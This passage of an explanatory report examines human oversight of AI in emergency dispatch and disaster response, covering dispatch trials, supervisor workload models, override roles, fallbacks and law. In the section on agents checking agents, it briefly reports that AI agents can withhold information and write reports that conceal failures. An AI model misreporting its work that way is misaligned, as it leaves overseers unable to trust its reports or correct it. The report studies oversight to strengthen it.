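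Of the 5,242 calls randomly assigned, the researchers compared the 654 that turned out to be real cardiac arrests and met the trial's other conditions.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

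None of these differences was statistically significant, although the program detected 85.0% of the arrests in all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. In the group that saw alerts, the alert appeared an average of about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. Dispatchers in that group missed 22 arrests even though an alert was on their main screen.

False alarms are the most likely reason. About 82% of the alerts were for calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest. The tool also did not explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes, so dispatchers had little basis for telling true alerts from false ones.

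Ignoring alerts also had some benefit. If dispatchers had followed every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. This would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, which Copenhagen could probably have managed. In a disaster with no free ambulances, following every alert could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

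The trial is weaker evidence against the alerts than it first appears. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an increase of 10 percentage points in recognition. But the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of those, so an increase that large was impossible. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range for the alerts' effect, from a decrease of 2 points to an increase of 7.

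The trial also could not measure automation bias caused by the absence of an alert, because calls the program did not flag were not randomized. Dispatchers could not tell whether a blank screen meant that the program had found nothing to flag, was withholding an alert, or was not running. The program missed a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small.

Later studies give stronger evidence that the program is fast than that it is useful. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. In one, by Byrsell and colleagues, a program recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In another, Blomberg and colleagues found that the arrests the program missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was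 breathing normally, or language barriers. Dispatchers probably find these calls hard too, so both may miss some of the same patients. Neither study was a new randomised test of whether alerts change what dispatchers do.

The only other randomised trial in the review is closer to AI coordination, because it was about who should get a scarce ambulance. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,245 situations at two Swedish dispatch centres in which an ambulance was available and at least two low-priority patients needed one. In about half of these situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient it rated as highest risk. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided where to send the ambulance.

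The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose pulse, breathing and other vital signs turned out to be worst, or tied for worst, on a standard score.

| Who chose the patient | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Staff without the software's advice | 62.5% |
| Staff with the software's advice | 68.3% |
| The software, if staff had always followed it | 72.2% |

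The advice seems to have helped, but the evidence is fragile. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations, and the gain of 5.8 points was only just statistically significant. They warn that it can lose significance if the computer uses different random numbers to fill in missing data. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

Although the last row of the table was calculated after the trial, it suggests that human approval did not improve the software's choices. Staff followed the advice in 80.9% of cases. Overriding it in the rest lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, which means that in those cases staff were correct about 20 percentage points less often than the software would have been.

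The Swedish trial tested whether dispatchers could improve on the software's medical ranking using mostly the same information, and they could not. Before asking for a comparison, the dispatchers set aside situations where the patients' locations affected the choice, or where a patient was in danger at the scene, such as from lying outdoors in the cold. The trial therefore left out much of the local knowledge that could make a human override valuable, so it does not show that dispatchers in a disaster should always follow the software.

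In an unplanned analysis, the median time between the comparison and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96 when staff saw the advice. Staff may have settled easy cases sooner, or thought less about every case.

### Refusing and correcting a planner's orders

Simulated disasters can test assignments that would be too dangerous to try in a real one. AtomicOrchid is a game in which players with phones run around a university campus, rescuing people, animals and supplies from an imaginary radioactive cloud. Each rescue needs two players with the right roles, such as a medic and a firefighter, so somebody has to keep forming new pairs.

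*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn and colleagues, 2015) describes three half-hour sessions with eight players each, most of them students. In the first, a human coordinator assigned the tasks, and the players rescued 8 of 16 targets. In the other two, a planning program assigned the tasks, and the players rescued 12 and 11 targets and stayed further from the cloud. One session without the program is far too little for a reliable comparison, and the researchers were mainly interested in how people dealt with the program's orders.

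Players did not treat orders as binding, whether they came from a human or the program. The human coordinator in the first session sent 43 assignments, but only two led to a completed rescue. The program issued about 50 over its two sessions. Players accepted 24 and rejected 11, and they did not agree on a response to many of the rest.

Every rejected order would have split up an existing pair or sent someone to join a more distant partner. The suggested partners were 86 metres apart on average in rejected orders and 12 metres in accepted ones. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) reports that players followed 91% of orders that kept a pair together, 50% of those that split a pair after it had finished a task, and 22% of those that interrupted a task.

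The players' objections had merit, because the program calculated travel distances but not the time people would spend looking for a new partner or arguing about whether to go. But after a refusal, the program made a new plan for everyone, so distant teams that had no say in the refusal could receive new orders without knowing why. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that the freedom to refuse could lead to poor performance if nobody keeps it in check. *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* proposes that the program allow for possible refusals when it makes the original plan.

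Fischer and colleagues then had coordinators at headquarters approve or change each of the program's assignments before players received it.

| | Headquarters could only watch and send messages | Headquarters had to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by players | 47% | 77% |
| Completed | 42% | 72% |
| Targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

Approval made the orders much more acceptable, but the players rescued about the same share of targets. Fewer confusing orders would still help in a real disaster, where crews have to trust the next order. The comparison is rough because different people took part and the researchers had also improved the screens.

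Two episodes help explain when an override works. In one, a pair of players were already walking to a target, but at least one of them had forgotten to press "accept", so the program proposed a new task for them. A coordinator saw them moving on the map, worked out what had happened and kept them on their task. In the other, a coordinator called the program's first plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. Two players "died", and the players completed only one of the three changed tasks.

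In the first episode, the coordinator noticed a fact missing from the program's records, while in the second, the coordinator simply preferred a different strategy. Two episodes from a game can't establish a rule, but the difference fits the Swedish result. People are more likely to improve a program's decision when they have information that it lacks.

Coordinators also approved some plans quickly and without discussion, which broke up pairs unnecessarily. Fischer and colleagues compare this to automation bias. It happened within half an hour, when the coordinators had a simple screen, only one job and no real victims to help.

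### A claim that AI outperforms human operators

If the AI were much better than people at disaster decisions, it might matter less that supervisors miss a few of its errors. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system was 38.93% more accurate than human operators with disaster experience, in a test that did not involve dispatching anyone.

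Participants labeled old tweets, satellite pictures and drone pictures, deciding, for example, whether a tweet was informative or whether a picture showed major damage. The researchers recruited the 61 participants largely through social media. Thirty were volunteers, 19 were disaster victims and only 12 were "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief. The AI chose the right label 88% of the time and the people 63.3%, a difference of 24.7 percentage points. Dividing that difference by the human score gives the 38.93%.

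The AI also received a confidence score for each possible label from image and text classifiers trained on the same collections, while participants saw only the tweet or picture. Picking the label with the highest score was right 82% of the time, so the "structured" decision-making in the paper's title added about six percentage points.

Some of the correct answers were also strange because the researchers, to simplify the task, counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite pictures but as "no damage" in drone pictures. A program can learn this convention from thousands of examples, but a sensible person who has seen only a short tutorial will often get it wrong.

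The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. It reports that the AI got a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 test scenarios. On a scale from −5 to 5, this would make its average at least 4.6, but the paper gives an average of 1.4.

The study is reasonable evidence that a trained classifier can sort disaster pictures into its own categories more accurately than people who have had only a short tutorial. It provides very little evidence about oversight, because nobody in it supervised the AI. A better test would show coordinators the AI's proposed assignments, including some mistakes, and count how many mistakes they corrected and how many good assignments they made worse.

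### How one supervisor falls behind

A supervisor who is good at spotting mistakes can still examine only so many decisions. Suppose one person clears 30 items an hour on average, some of them much faster than others, and items arrive at random. If λ items arrive each hour, standard queueing theory gives the average time from an item's arrival to the person's decision, in minutes:

60 / (30 − λ)

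When 20 items arrive an hour, each takes 6 minutes on average, including two minutes of checking. At 28 an hour, the average rises to 30 minutes. The delay becomes five times as long with only 40% more work because a person who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a rush.

Checking can also create more work. A rejected order needs a replacement, a new assignment affects another crew, and a caller who has waited too long rings again. London's exception messages multiplied in a similar way in 1992. If each item to check leads to 0.3 more on average, and those lead to more at the same rate, 20 original items become 20 / (1 − 0.3), or about 28.6 in total.

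| New items an hour | Extra items each one produces | Total items an hour | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 6 minutes |
| 28 | 0 | 28 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 0.3 | 28.6 | 42 minutes |
| 21 | 0.3 | 30 | Keeps growing |

In the last row, one more item an hour would overwhelm the supervisor. In the third row, adding a second supervisor working from the same queue would cut the average from 42 minutes to about 2.6. But many American counties have at most one full-time emergency manager, so they could not easily provide a second person for the night.

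These are long-run averages, and a short surge might end before the delay grew that long. The model also uses a constant working pace, although a supervisor with a long queue will probably hurry. If the supervisor in the third row spent one minute on each item instead of two, the average time would fall to less than two minutes and the queue would look healthy, but the supervisor would probably catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI's requests stop paying attention to what they are approving.

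An agency could get a better idea of how well its oversight works by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the supervisor stops at different workloads. It can't judge this by how quickly staff clear the items on their screens.

### AI agents that check other agents

A second AI agent could also shorten the queue by checking the first one's decisions and sending only the doubtful ones to a person. If it sent a person 10 of the 20 new items each hour, the average time in the example would fall from 42 minutes to less than 4, even with the extra items they produced.

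If a checking agent decides what the person sees, the person never sees the mistakes that the agent misses. How many of those the person would have caught depends on whether the two have the same blind spots. Suppose each would catch 60% of errors when looking at everything. If both checked everything and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. If they missed exactly the same errors, they would still catch only 60%. When the agent decides what the person sees, they can catch at most 60% in either case, because the person can't catch an error that the agent has passed as safe.

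Two copies of one model reading the same outdated map are likely to miss many of the same errors. A checking agent would be more useful if it could compare the map with a different source of information, such as the crews' radio messages.

Agents may also leave the checking to one another. Groups of people often do this when each person assumes somebody else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, AI agents running on one of the models tested were much less likely to take any action in teams of sixteen than in teams of four. Those agents were sharing resources, not checking one another, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding agents always increases checking.

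Making one agent responsible for checking the others might help. A company can choose one of its own agents, but in a disaster a fire department, a sheriff and a relief charity may each bring their own. These organisations would first have to agree on whose agent checks the others and what it may stop. Quarantelli found that human organisations disagreed over similar questions of authority.

A person who supervises the checking agent also depends on its reports. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can fail to pass on information another agent needs, and can produce reports that conceal failures. The supervisor therefore needs access to a crew's original message as well as the agent's summary of it.

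### Whether better design can restore oversight

Mitchell and colleagues think that the way companies now build and use agents makes human oversight worse over time. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. Supervising an agent takes attention, an up-to-date picture of events and skill in the task itself.
2. Agents produce plans and reports faster than people can read them, and constant requests for approval wear down attention.
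3. As agents take over the task, people lose the practice that they need to judge it.

A human approver protects against fewer and fewer mistakes. One reason, described in Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", is that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Steps 1 and 2 fit the call-centre and game results fairly well. Step 3 is harder to establish for dispatch, because much of the recent evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programmers and people writing essays. The Swedish trial is slight evidence against it. Over nearly four years, staff did not become more likely to follow the software, and their choices without its advice got neither better nor worse. But they saw the advice in only about 14 of the analysed situations a month across two centres, so they still had plenty of practice. A centre where software proposes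 every assignment might get a different result.

The opposing view is that poor design causes most of the trouble and better design can fix it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since they want developers to build in deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and employers to rotate staff and preserve their skills. Lee and colleagues recommend setting alert thresholds for each task, because missing a cardiac arrest and misjudging a low-priority patient have different consequences. A higher threshold in Copenhagen would have produced fewer false alerts but more missed arrests.

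In Sweden, showing staff how confident the software was made little difference to how often they followed its choices. The software marked its choice in red when it was confident and in orange when it was not. Red choices were correct 78.5% of the time and orange ones 67.4%. Staff followed red choices 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%.

Changing the procedure may work better than changing the colour. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if the software had made the choices it was confident about and staff had made the rest, 71.8% would have been correct, almost the same as always following the software. A centre could therefore limit its discussions to about half the cases without losing much accuracy. But staff did no better than the software even on the cases where it was least sure, so they would need to bring information to the discussions that the software lacked. Rastogi and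 colleagues gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations, this reduced anchoring and made the joint decisions more accurate.

Selective checking has a serious weakness in a disaster, because software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If a program's records falsely showed a free boat next to the care home, nothing would trigger a request for human help.

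An agency could guard against this by adding random checks. Of 20 new decisions an hour, the software might refer the five it rates least certain and two chosen at random from the rest. If each still produced 0.3 more items, the supervisor would have 10 an hour, averaging three minutes each. Two random checks an hour would catch few errors directly, but over a long night they could show that the decisions the software rated as more certain had started to go wrong. The checks would be most useful if the supervisor called the crew instead of rechecking the map the software had used.

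## Who may override, and what happens when the system is switched off

An override can mean anything from one crew declining one order to a commander shutting down the whole system, and these acts call for different people with different knowledge. A boat crew sent down a blocked street may already have turned back by the time a supervisor calls. The crew can see that the street is blocked, but it can't tell whether another boat is free or whether the program is making the same mistake all over town.

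### Four kinds of override

| Act | Who is best placed | What they must know | What the system should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one assignment | Field crew | Whether they can do the job safely, or at all | Reopen the call, record the reason, look for another crew |
| Replace an assignment | Dispatcher or coordinator | Which crews are free and which calls would wait | Tell every crew affected, keep the person's choice fixed, replan around it |
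| Narrow what the system may decide | Incident commander | Whether the errors form a pattern, and who will take over the decisions | Stop making those decisions, hand over unfinished ones, keep supplying information |
| Switch the system off | Incident commander or head of the dispatch centre | Whether the fallback can carry the load | Stop sending orders, leave a dated copy of all open calls and crew positions |

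Refusing an instruction takes the least knowledge. The crew of Boat 4 doesn't need a better plan to know that it can't get past a fallen bridge. But the program needs the reason for the refusal to direct other crews. It can send Boat 2 down the same street if Boat 4 has engine trouble, but it has to keep every boat away from a fallen bridge. If it records only "refused", it may send Boat 2 to the same bridge.

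Replanning should also disturb as few people as possible. In the rescue game AtomicOrchid, when one pair refused its orders, distant, uninvolved teams could receive new ones. A program could avoid this by keeping other teams' orders unchanged unless a change would save, say, ten minutes.

Narrowing the program's authority makes sense when the same error keeps coming back. Suppose the coordinator has corrected five orders in Hillside within half an hour because the records there are out of date. The commander could remove Hillside from the program's control and let it keep assigning boats in Harbour, where its records are good. Switching the whole system off would also end the good assignments in Harbour.

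Many factory machines have an emergency stop that any worker may press, but only a supervisor may restart the machine. A dispatch centre could similarly let any dispatcher pause new orders for five minutes. Letting any dispatcher shut the system down would be riskier than letting any worker stop a machine, because a shutdown can leave forty callers waiting.

Elected officials are the right people to decide, before a flood, what the system may do and whose needs come first, because voters can hold them accountable for those choices. To do this, they have to know the system exists. During the flood, they have no better view of a boat's situation than the coordinator has, and a mayor who redirects boats by phone will mostly help people who can reach the mayor.

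### Whether crews should need permission

Crews have good reasons to want to depart from an order without asking. They can see the current, they bear the danger, and asking takes time and a working radio. Banning this may also make the records less accurate. London's ambulance crews kept making informal swaps in 1992, and each swap left a wrong record. A crew that expects a reprimand has one more reason not to report what it did.

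The objection is that every unreported departure spoils the plan for everyone else. If each of six crews has a 10% chance of doing something other than what the program has recorded, and the crews act independently, the chance that all six records are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With twenty crews it is 12%. An unreported departure is also worse than an open refusal, because a refused call goes back on the list, while the program counts a silently abandoned one as covered and sends nobody else.

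This is a better argument for prompt reporting than for asking permission. A crew could turn away first, press one button within a few minutes and explain later. For crews that forget, the software could compare the boat's track with its order and send them a query about any mismatch.

A crew that departs from its instructions can do harm even if it reports the change. Suppose a crew on its way to twenty care-home residents passes a man on a shed roof. The crew can see how fast the water is rising around him, while the coordinator has the latest report from the care home, and a good decision depends on both. The crew should stop if he is about to be swept away, but if he is safe for an hour, it should report him and carry on.

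A workable rule would let crews override the program when they have information it lacks, but not merely because they prefer another target. That fits the Swedish ambulance trial, where dispatchers who had mostly the same information as the software made its choices worse by overriding them. The rule is hard to enforce because a crew can nearly always find a reason to override. Reviewing overrides afterwards would at least show which crews had good reasons.

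None of this binds the volunteers, who can refuse an assignment or go home whenever they like. The program should plan for some of them to refuse.

### Orders that give the purpose

Armies dealt with lost messages and outdated orders long before dispatch centres did. In the nineteenth century, the Prussian army developed what is now often called mission command, in which commanders state the task and its purpose and leave the method to the person who carries it out. The commander's "intent" describes the result the commander wants.

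In an earlier example, Admiral Nelson told his captains before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805 that if they could not see or understand his signals, they could not go far wrong by placing their ships alongside an enemy's. This gave every captain something useful to do when smoke hid the signals. Dynes blamed military thinking for emergency planners' faith in command and control, but military practice also offers one of the best alternatives.

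In the flood, the instruction "Go to the care home by Mill Street" is useless once Mill Street is blocked. A crew told to "get the ground-floor residents above the water by 21:40" could still land nearby if it can't bring its boat to the door, and help the staff carry people upstairs.

Telling people the purpose works less well when they are strangers. Nelson's captains had the same profession and training, but a sheriff's deputy and a volunteer who met each other that evening may understand the same sentence differently. Someone also has to divide the work among the crews.

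A program that minimises the total waiting time across forty calls may assign Boat 4 without a purpose that can be stated in a sentence. A language model could write one afterwards, but it might be convincing and wrong. It would be safer for the commander to set the purposes first and for the program to assign crews within them.

### Rules for lost contact

Before a crew loses contact, it needs to know how long its last order holds and what to do after that. The order should give an end time, such as "until 21:25". If the rule were "fifteen minutes after we lose touch", the crew and the centre might start counting at different moments, and each could think for a while that the other was deciding. Computer scientists call a right that expires unless renewed a "lease", and they use leases to stop two machines from changing the same file when the link between them fails.

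When the time limit runs out, the system's authority over the boat lapses and the senior person on board decides. Too short a limit would make crews drop out of the plan whenever the signal briefly failed, while too long a limit would have them following orders that no longer made sense. In the illustrative boat model, a central record was worth acting on for about ten minutes, so the limit for a moving boat should probably be closer to 15 minutes than to two hours. A crew guarding a floodgate could have a much longer limit.

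Prohibitions should not expire in this way. If the centre has told crews to stay away from a live power line, losing radio contact doesn't make the line safe.

Crews should be able to carry out the default task without further coordination. A crew might finish any rescue under way, search its own list of streets, chalk the time on each house searched, and come to the school at ten o'clock. Separate lists keep crews from searching the same streets, and the meeting restores contact even if no radio works.

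### One rescue from order to reconnection

These rules could work together as follows in the flooded town:

| Time | Boat 4's crew | Dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Accepts an order to move the care home's ground-floor residents by 21:40 | The program proposed the order and the coordinator approved it |
| 21:06 | Finds the bridge down and refuses | The program closes the bridge to all boats and reopens the call |
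| 21:08 | Accepts a call to a family on a roof in River Street, with an order that holds until 21:25 | The coordinator sends Boat 2 to the care home from the other side; the remaining boats keep their tasks |
| 21:12 | Loses contact when the phone mast fails, and carries on | Boat 4 turns grey on the map, marked "last heard 21:12" |
| 21:20 | Takes four people off the roof and chalks the time on the wall | A new order for Boat 4 can't get through |
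| 21:25 | Starts deciding for itself: takes the family to the school, then searches River Street | The program marks the roof call "unconfirmed" |
| 21:40 | Finds three more people | Boat 6 passes the house and reports the chalk mark |
| 22:00 | Comes to the school and reconnects | The program compares the two logs |

At 21:25 the coordinator doesn't know whether Boat 4 has rescued the family or sunk on the way. Sending another boat would take time that somebody else needs, but the family could drown without one. The coordinator asks Boat 6 to look because it will soon be passing. If no boat were near and the water were rising quickly, it would be better to send one and risk a wasted trip.

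The order that failed to get through at 21:20 should not arrive at 22:00. A system that delivered every queued order on reconnection could send Boat 4 to a call that another crew had finished half an hour earlier.

A sensible rule for combining the logs is to trust the crew's log for what the crew did and saw, and the centre's for everything else, but this does not settle every discrepancy. Suppose the original caller reported five people on the roof and the crew brought down four. A program that filled in the most likely answer might treat this as a miscount and close the call. The coordinator should ask the crew instead, because the fifth person may have left earlier with a neighbour, or the crew may never have heard that there was a fifth.

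The program should assign Boat 4 again only after the crew confirms that the boat is ready, because it may be short of fuel or have a passenger who needs a hospital.

### A fallback that works on a bad night

Losing the whole system creates the same problems for every crew at once. Staff need a recent copy of the records, enough people to work without the software, and a way to put the records back together afterwards.

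Staffing is the part that automation is most likely to erode. Suppose software lets four dispatchers do work that used to take ten, and the agency cuts the other six posts to save money. The commander can still switch the software off, but doing so would be very dangerous because the centre would have only 40% of the staff it needs. The agency has therefore given up much of its power to override.

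Keeping a recent copy of the records is easier. The centre could print all open calls and crew positions every ten minutes, along with telephone numbers for the crews and hospitals. If the system crashed, staff would have records at most ten minutes old. Each crew also needs its own copy of the map and its list of streets.

Regular practice with paper doesn't guarantee a good fallback. HeraldNet's *Review finds problems with Seattle 911 call center* reports that staff passed information to dispatchers on paper slips because the centre's software frequently froze. They must have had plenty of practice, but some callers were getting busy signals.

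Drills should happen at peak load. London's paper fallback fell behind on New Year's Day 2017 but coped that April, when managers had chosen a quiet night for planned maintenance. A centre could test its fallback on a busy Saturday without endangering callers by sending copies of the live calls to a second team. That team would assign crews on paper while the main room handled the real calls on the computer. Managers could then count the calls the paper team lost and measure how far it fell behind. A county with one emergency manager would have to borrow the second team from its neighbours.

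Merging the paper records into the computer can take longer than the outage. Suppose staff have 60 paper records when the computer comes back and can enter 30 an hour. If they keep writing new calls on paper, at 20 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes six hours to clear. If new calls go straight into the computer, the backlog clears in two hours, but until then the computer may list boats as free when they are out on jobs recorded only on paper. Staff can reduce this danger by entering unfinished jobs first, which takes 24 minutes if 12 of the 60 are still open.

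### New Orleans and Seattle

New Orleans uses an AI program to handle repeat 911 calls about the same car crash, and callers can easily get past it. OPCD, the district that runs the city's 911 service, describes the program in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The AI answers only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. It asks whether the call is about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. Callers who say yes may hang up, or stay on the line if they were in the crash or have more to report.

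The district has used the tool since autumn 2023 and keeps a recording of each call. It issued the explanation after a newspaper reported that AI would answer calls instead of people. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that the newspaper later corrected its story. Government Technology reports that the centre, which is about 40% short of full staffing, estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day.

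The design is good because the caller, who knows what the emergency is, can override the machine with one word. The override matters because a circle with a 200-metre radius covers about 12.6 hectares, and someone inside it may be having a heart attack. The district says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool, though an internal audit is weaker evidence than an outside one.

A hurricane would test the design much harder. The AI answers only when all the call-takers are busy, so a caller sent back to a human would face a long queue. The centre would have to make sure that callers who answer "no" keep their place in it. Removing duplicate calls would still help, but a rule written for crashes would not transfer easily to floods, where two callers 200 metres apart may be on different roofs.

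Seattle's dispatchers also make the final decision, but the public had no chance to question the system for more than two years. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that software from the Danish company Corti has listened to the fire department's medical calls and shown live prompts since December 2023. A prompt suggests transferring a caller to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line, which is exempt from the usual ambulance response-time standards, and some callers may wait hours.

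Dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty. The department had no figures to show whether the prompts helped callers. In its publicity, Corti credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the department corrected to 32%. Neither figure measures whether the right callers were sent there. The department's medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but they did not.

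When city council members began asking questions in September 2026, the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told them that dispatchers make the final decision but acknowledged a gap in tracking calls, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026). Councilmember Rob Saka insisted that people must remain in the loop "end to end". A dispatcher was already in the loop for the decision itself, but the city did not know what happened to callers afterwards, so nobody could judge whether dispatchers were overriding the prompts too often or too seldom. Officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

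The secrecy also left the council unable to narrow the system's role. A city technology officer recommended in 2019 that the department plan to share details with the public, but The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that the advice apparently had almost no effect.

The department has been more open about a newer Corti product than it was about the software that influences who gets an ambulance. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of software that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients to help with notes. Paramedics tell patients about it first, and patients can refuse. A 911 caller can't spend time on a consent form, but the city could have told residents about the prompts in advance.

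### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on overriding such systems, but they do not apply yet. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, and deciding which calls they should answer first. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review.

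Article 14 of the Act will then require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it with a button or something similar. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

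Article 14 requires that stopping the system bring it to a halt in a "safe state". For a factory robot, that may mean standing still. A dispatch system cannot safely just stop while callers are waiting, so its safe state has to be a fallback that people can use at once. Article 14 also protects the power of whoever is assigned to oversee the system, usually someone at a screen, but it gives no separate right of refusal to a boat crew.

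Some disaster tools fall outside the emergency-dispatch entry. A program that ranks rescue calls is clearly covered, but one that sends generators to shelters probably isn't, unless another entry applies. Providers can also claim an exemption for some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the supplier of a tool like the one in New Orleans might claim it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on emergency calls and dispatch.

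Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach to oversight suits AI agents badly, because developers intend agents to work largely without people. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release and that each organisation's role is clear. Both assumptions look weak in a disaster, where several agencies' agents may exchange requests and change plans every minute.

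The main American federal rules are in Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the White House budget office. It set requirements for federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. The Federal Emergency Management Agency would have to follow it, but Seattle's fire department and a county dispatch centre would not.

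Federal agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also provide a fail-safe where feasible. The memorandum sensibly allows for a safety mechanism that may have to act before anyone can approve the action, but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

Adding a human approver does not automatically exempt a system from these rules, but an agency could argue that a mere suggestion is not a "principal basis" for the decision. That argument is weak if staff nearly always follow the suggestion. Swedish dispatchers followed the suggestions they were given about four times in five.

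An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. A disaster is an obvious occasion for such a waiver, but it is also when a bad system could do the most harm. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and found that some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

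### Who gets the blame

Rules that put a person in charge of a system also provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's accident may fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the system and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

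A coordinator with a thirty-second veto could easily be blamed for an order they had no time to check. If the program issues forty orders in ten minutes and a proper check takes two minutes, the coordinator can check only five. If the twenty-third order sends a crew under a collapsing bridge, the log will show that a named person could have stopped it and didn't. But the agency should answer for that outcome, because it made it likely by setting the thirty-second limit and staffing the desk with one person.

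A coordinator who had a crew's warning on the screen and ten quiet minutes to read it still bears responsibility. A fair inquiry would use records of the workload that night to establish whether the person had the time, information, authority and practice to intervene.

Blame also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. If staff get into trouble for overriding the program but never for following it, they will learn to follow it. Seattle's policy of not penalising dispatchers who ignore prompts is sensible for this reason. Crews who refuse an order in good faith need the same protection.

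Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies also make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would review that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

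This criticism applies well to Seattle, where officials answered questions about the software by pointing to the dispatcher's authority but had no figures on whether the arrangement worked.

One reply is that the criticism is strongest where the person and the program work from the same information. A boat crew that refuses an order because the bridge has fallen has information the program lacks, and a requirement to let the crew refuse is valuable even if the coordinator is poor at spotting errors. A second reply is that people can narrow a system's role or switch it off without catching each mistake, because a rising number of refusals from Hillside may be enough to show that something is wrong. Neither reply justifies a policy that relies on one tired person to approve every order.

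Green's proposal is also harder to apply to tools that nobody planned to use. An agency can review its dispatch software before a disaster, but the volunteers who mapped pleas for help after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye built their system within days. Requiring public approval first would have kept it out of use when it was most needed. A reasonable compromise would let officials use an improvised tool at once to provide information or propose assignments, but not to issue orders until somebody has tested it.
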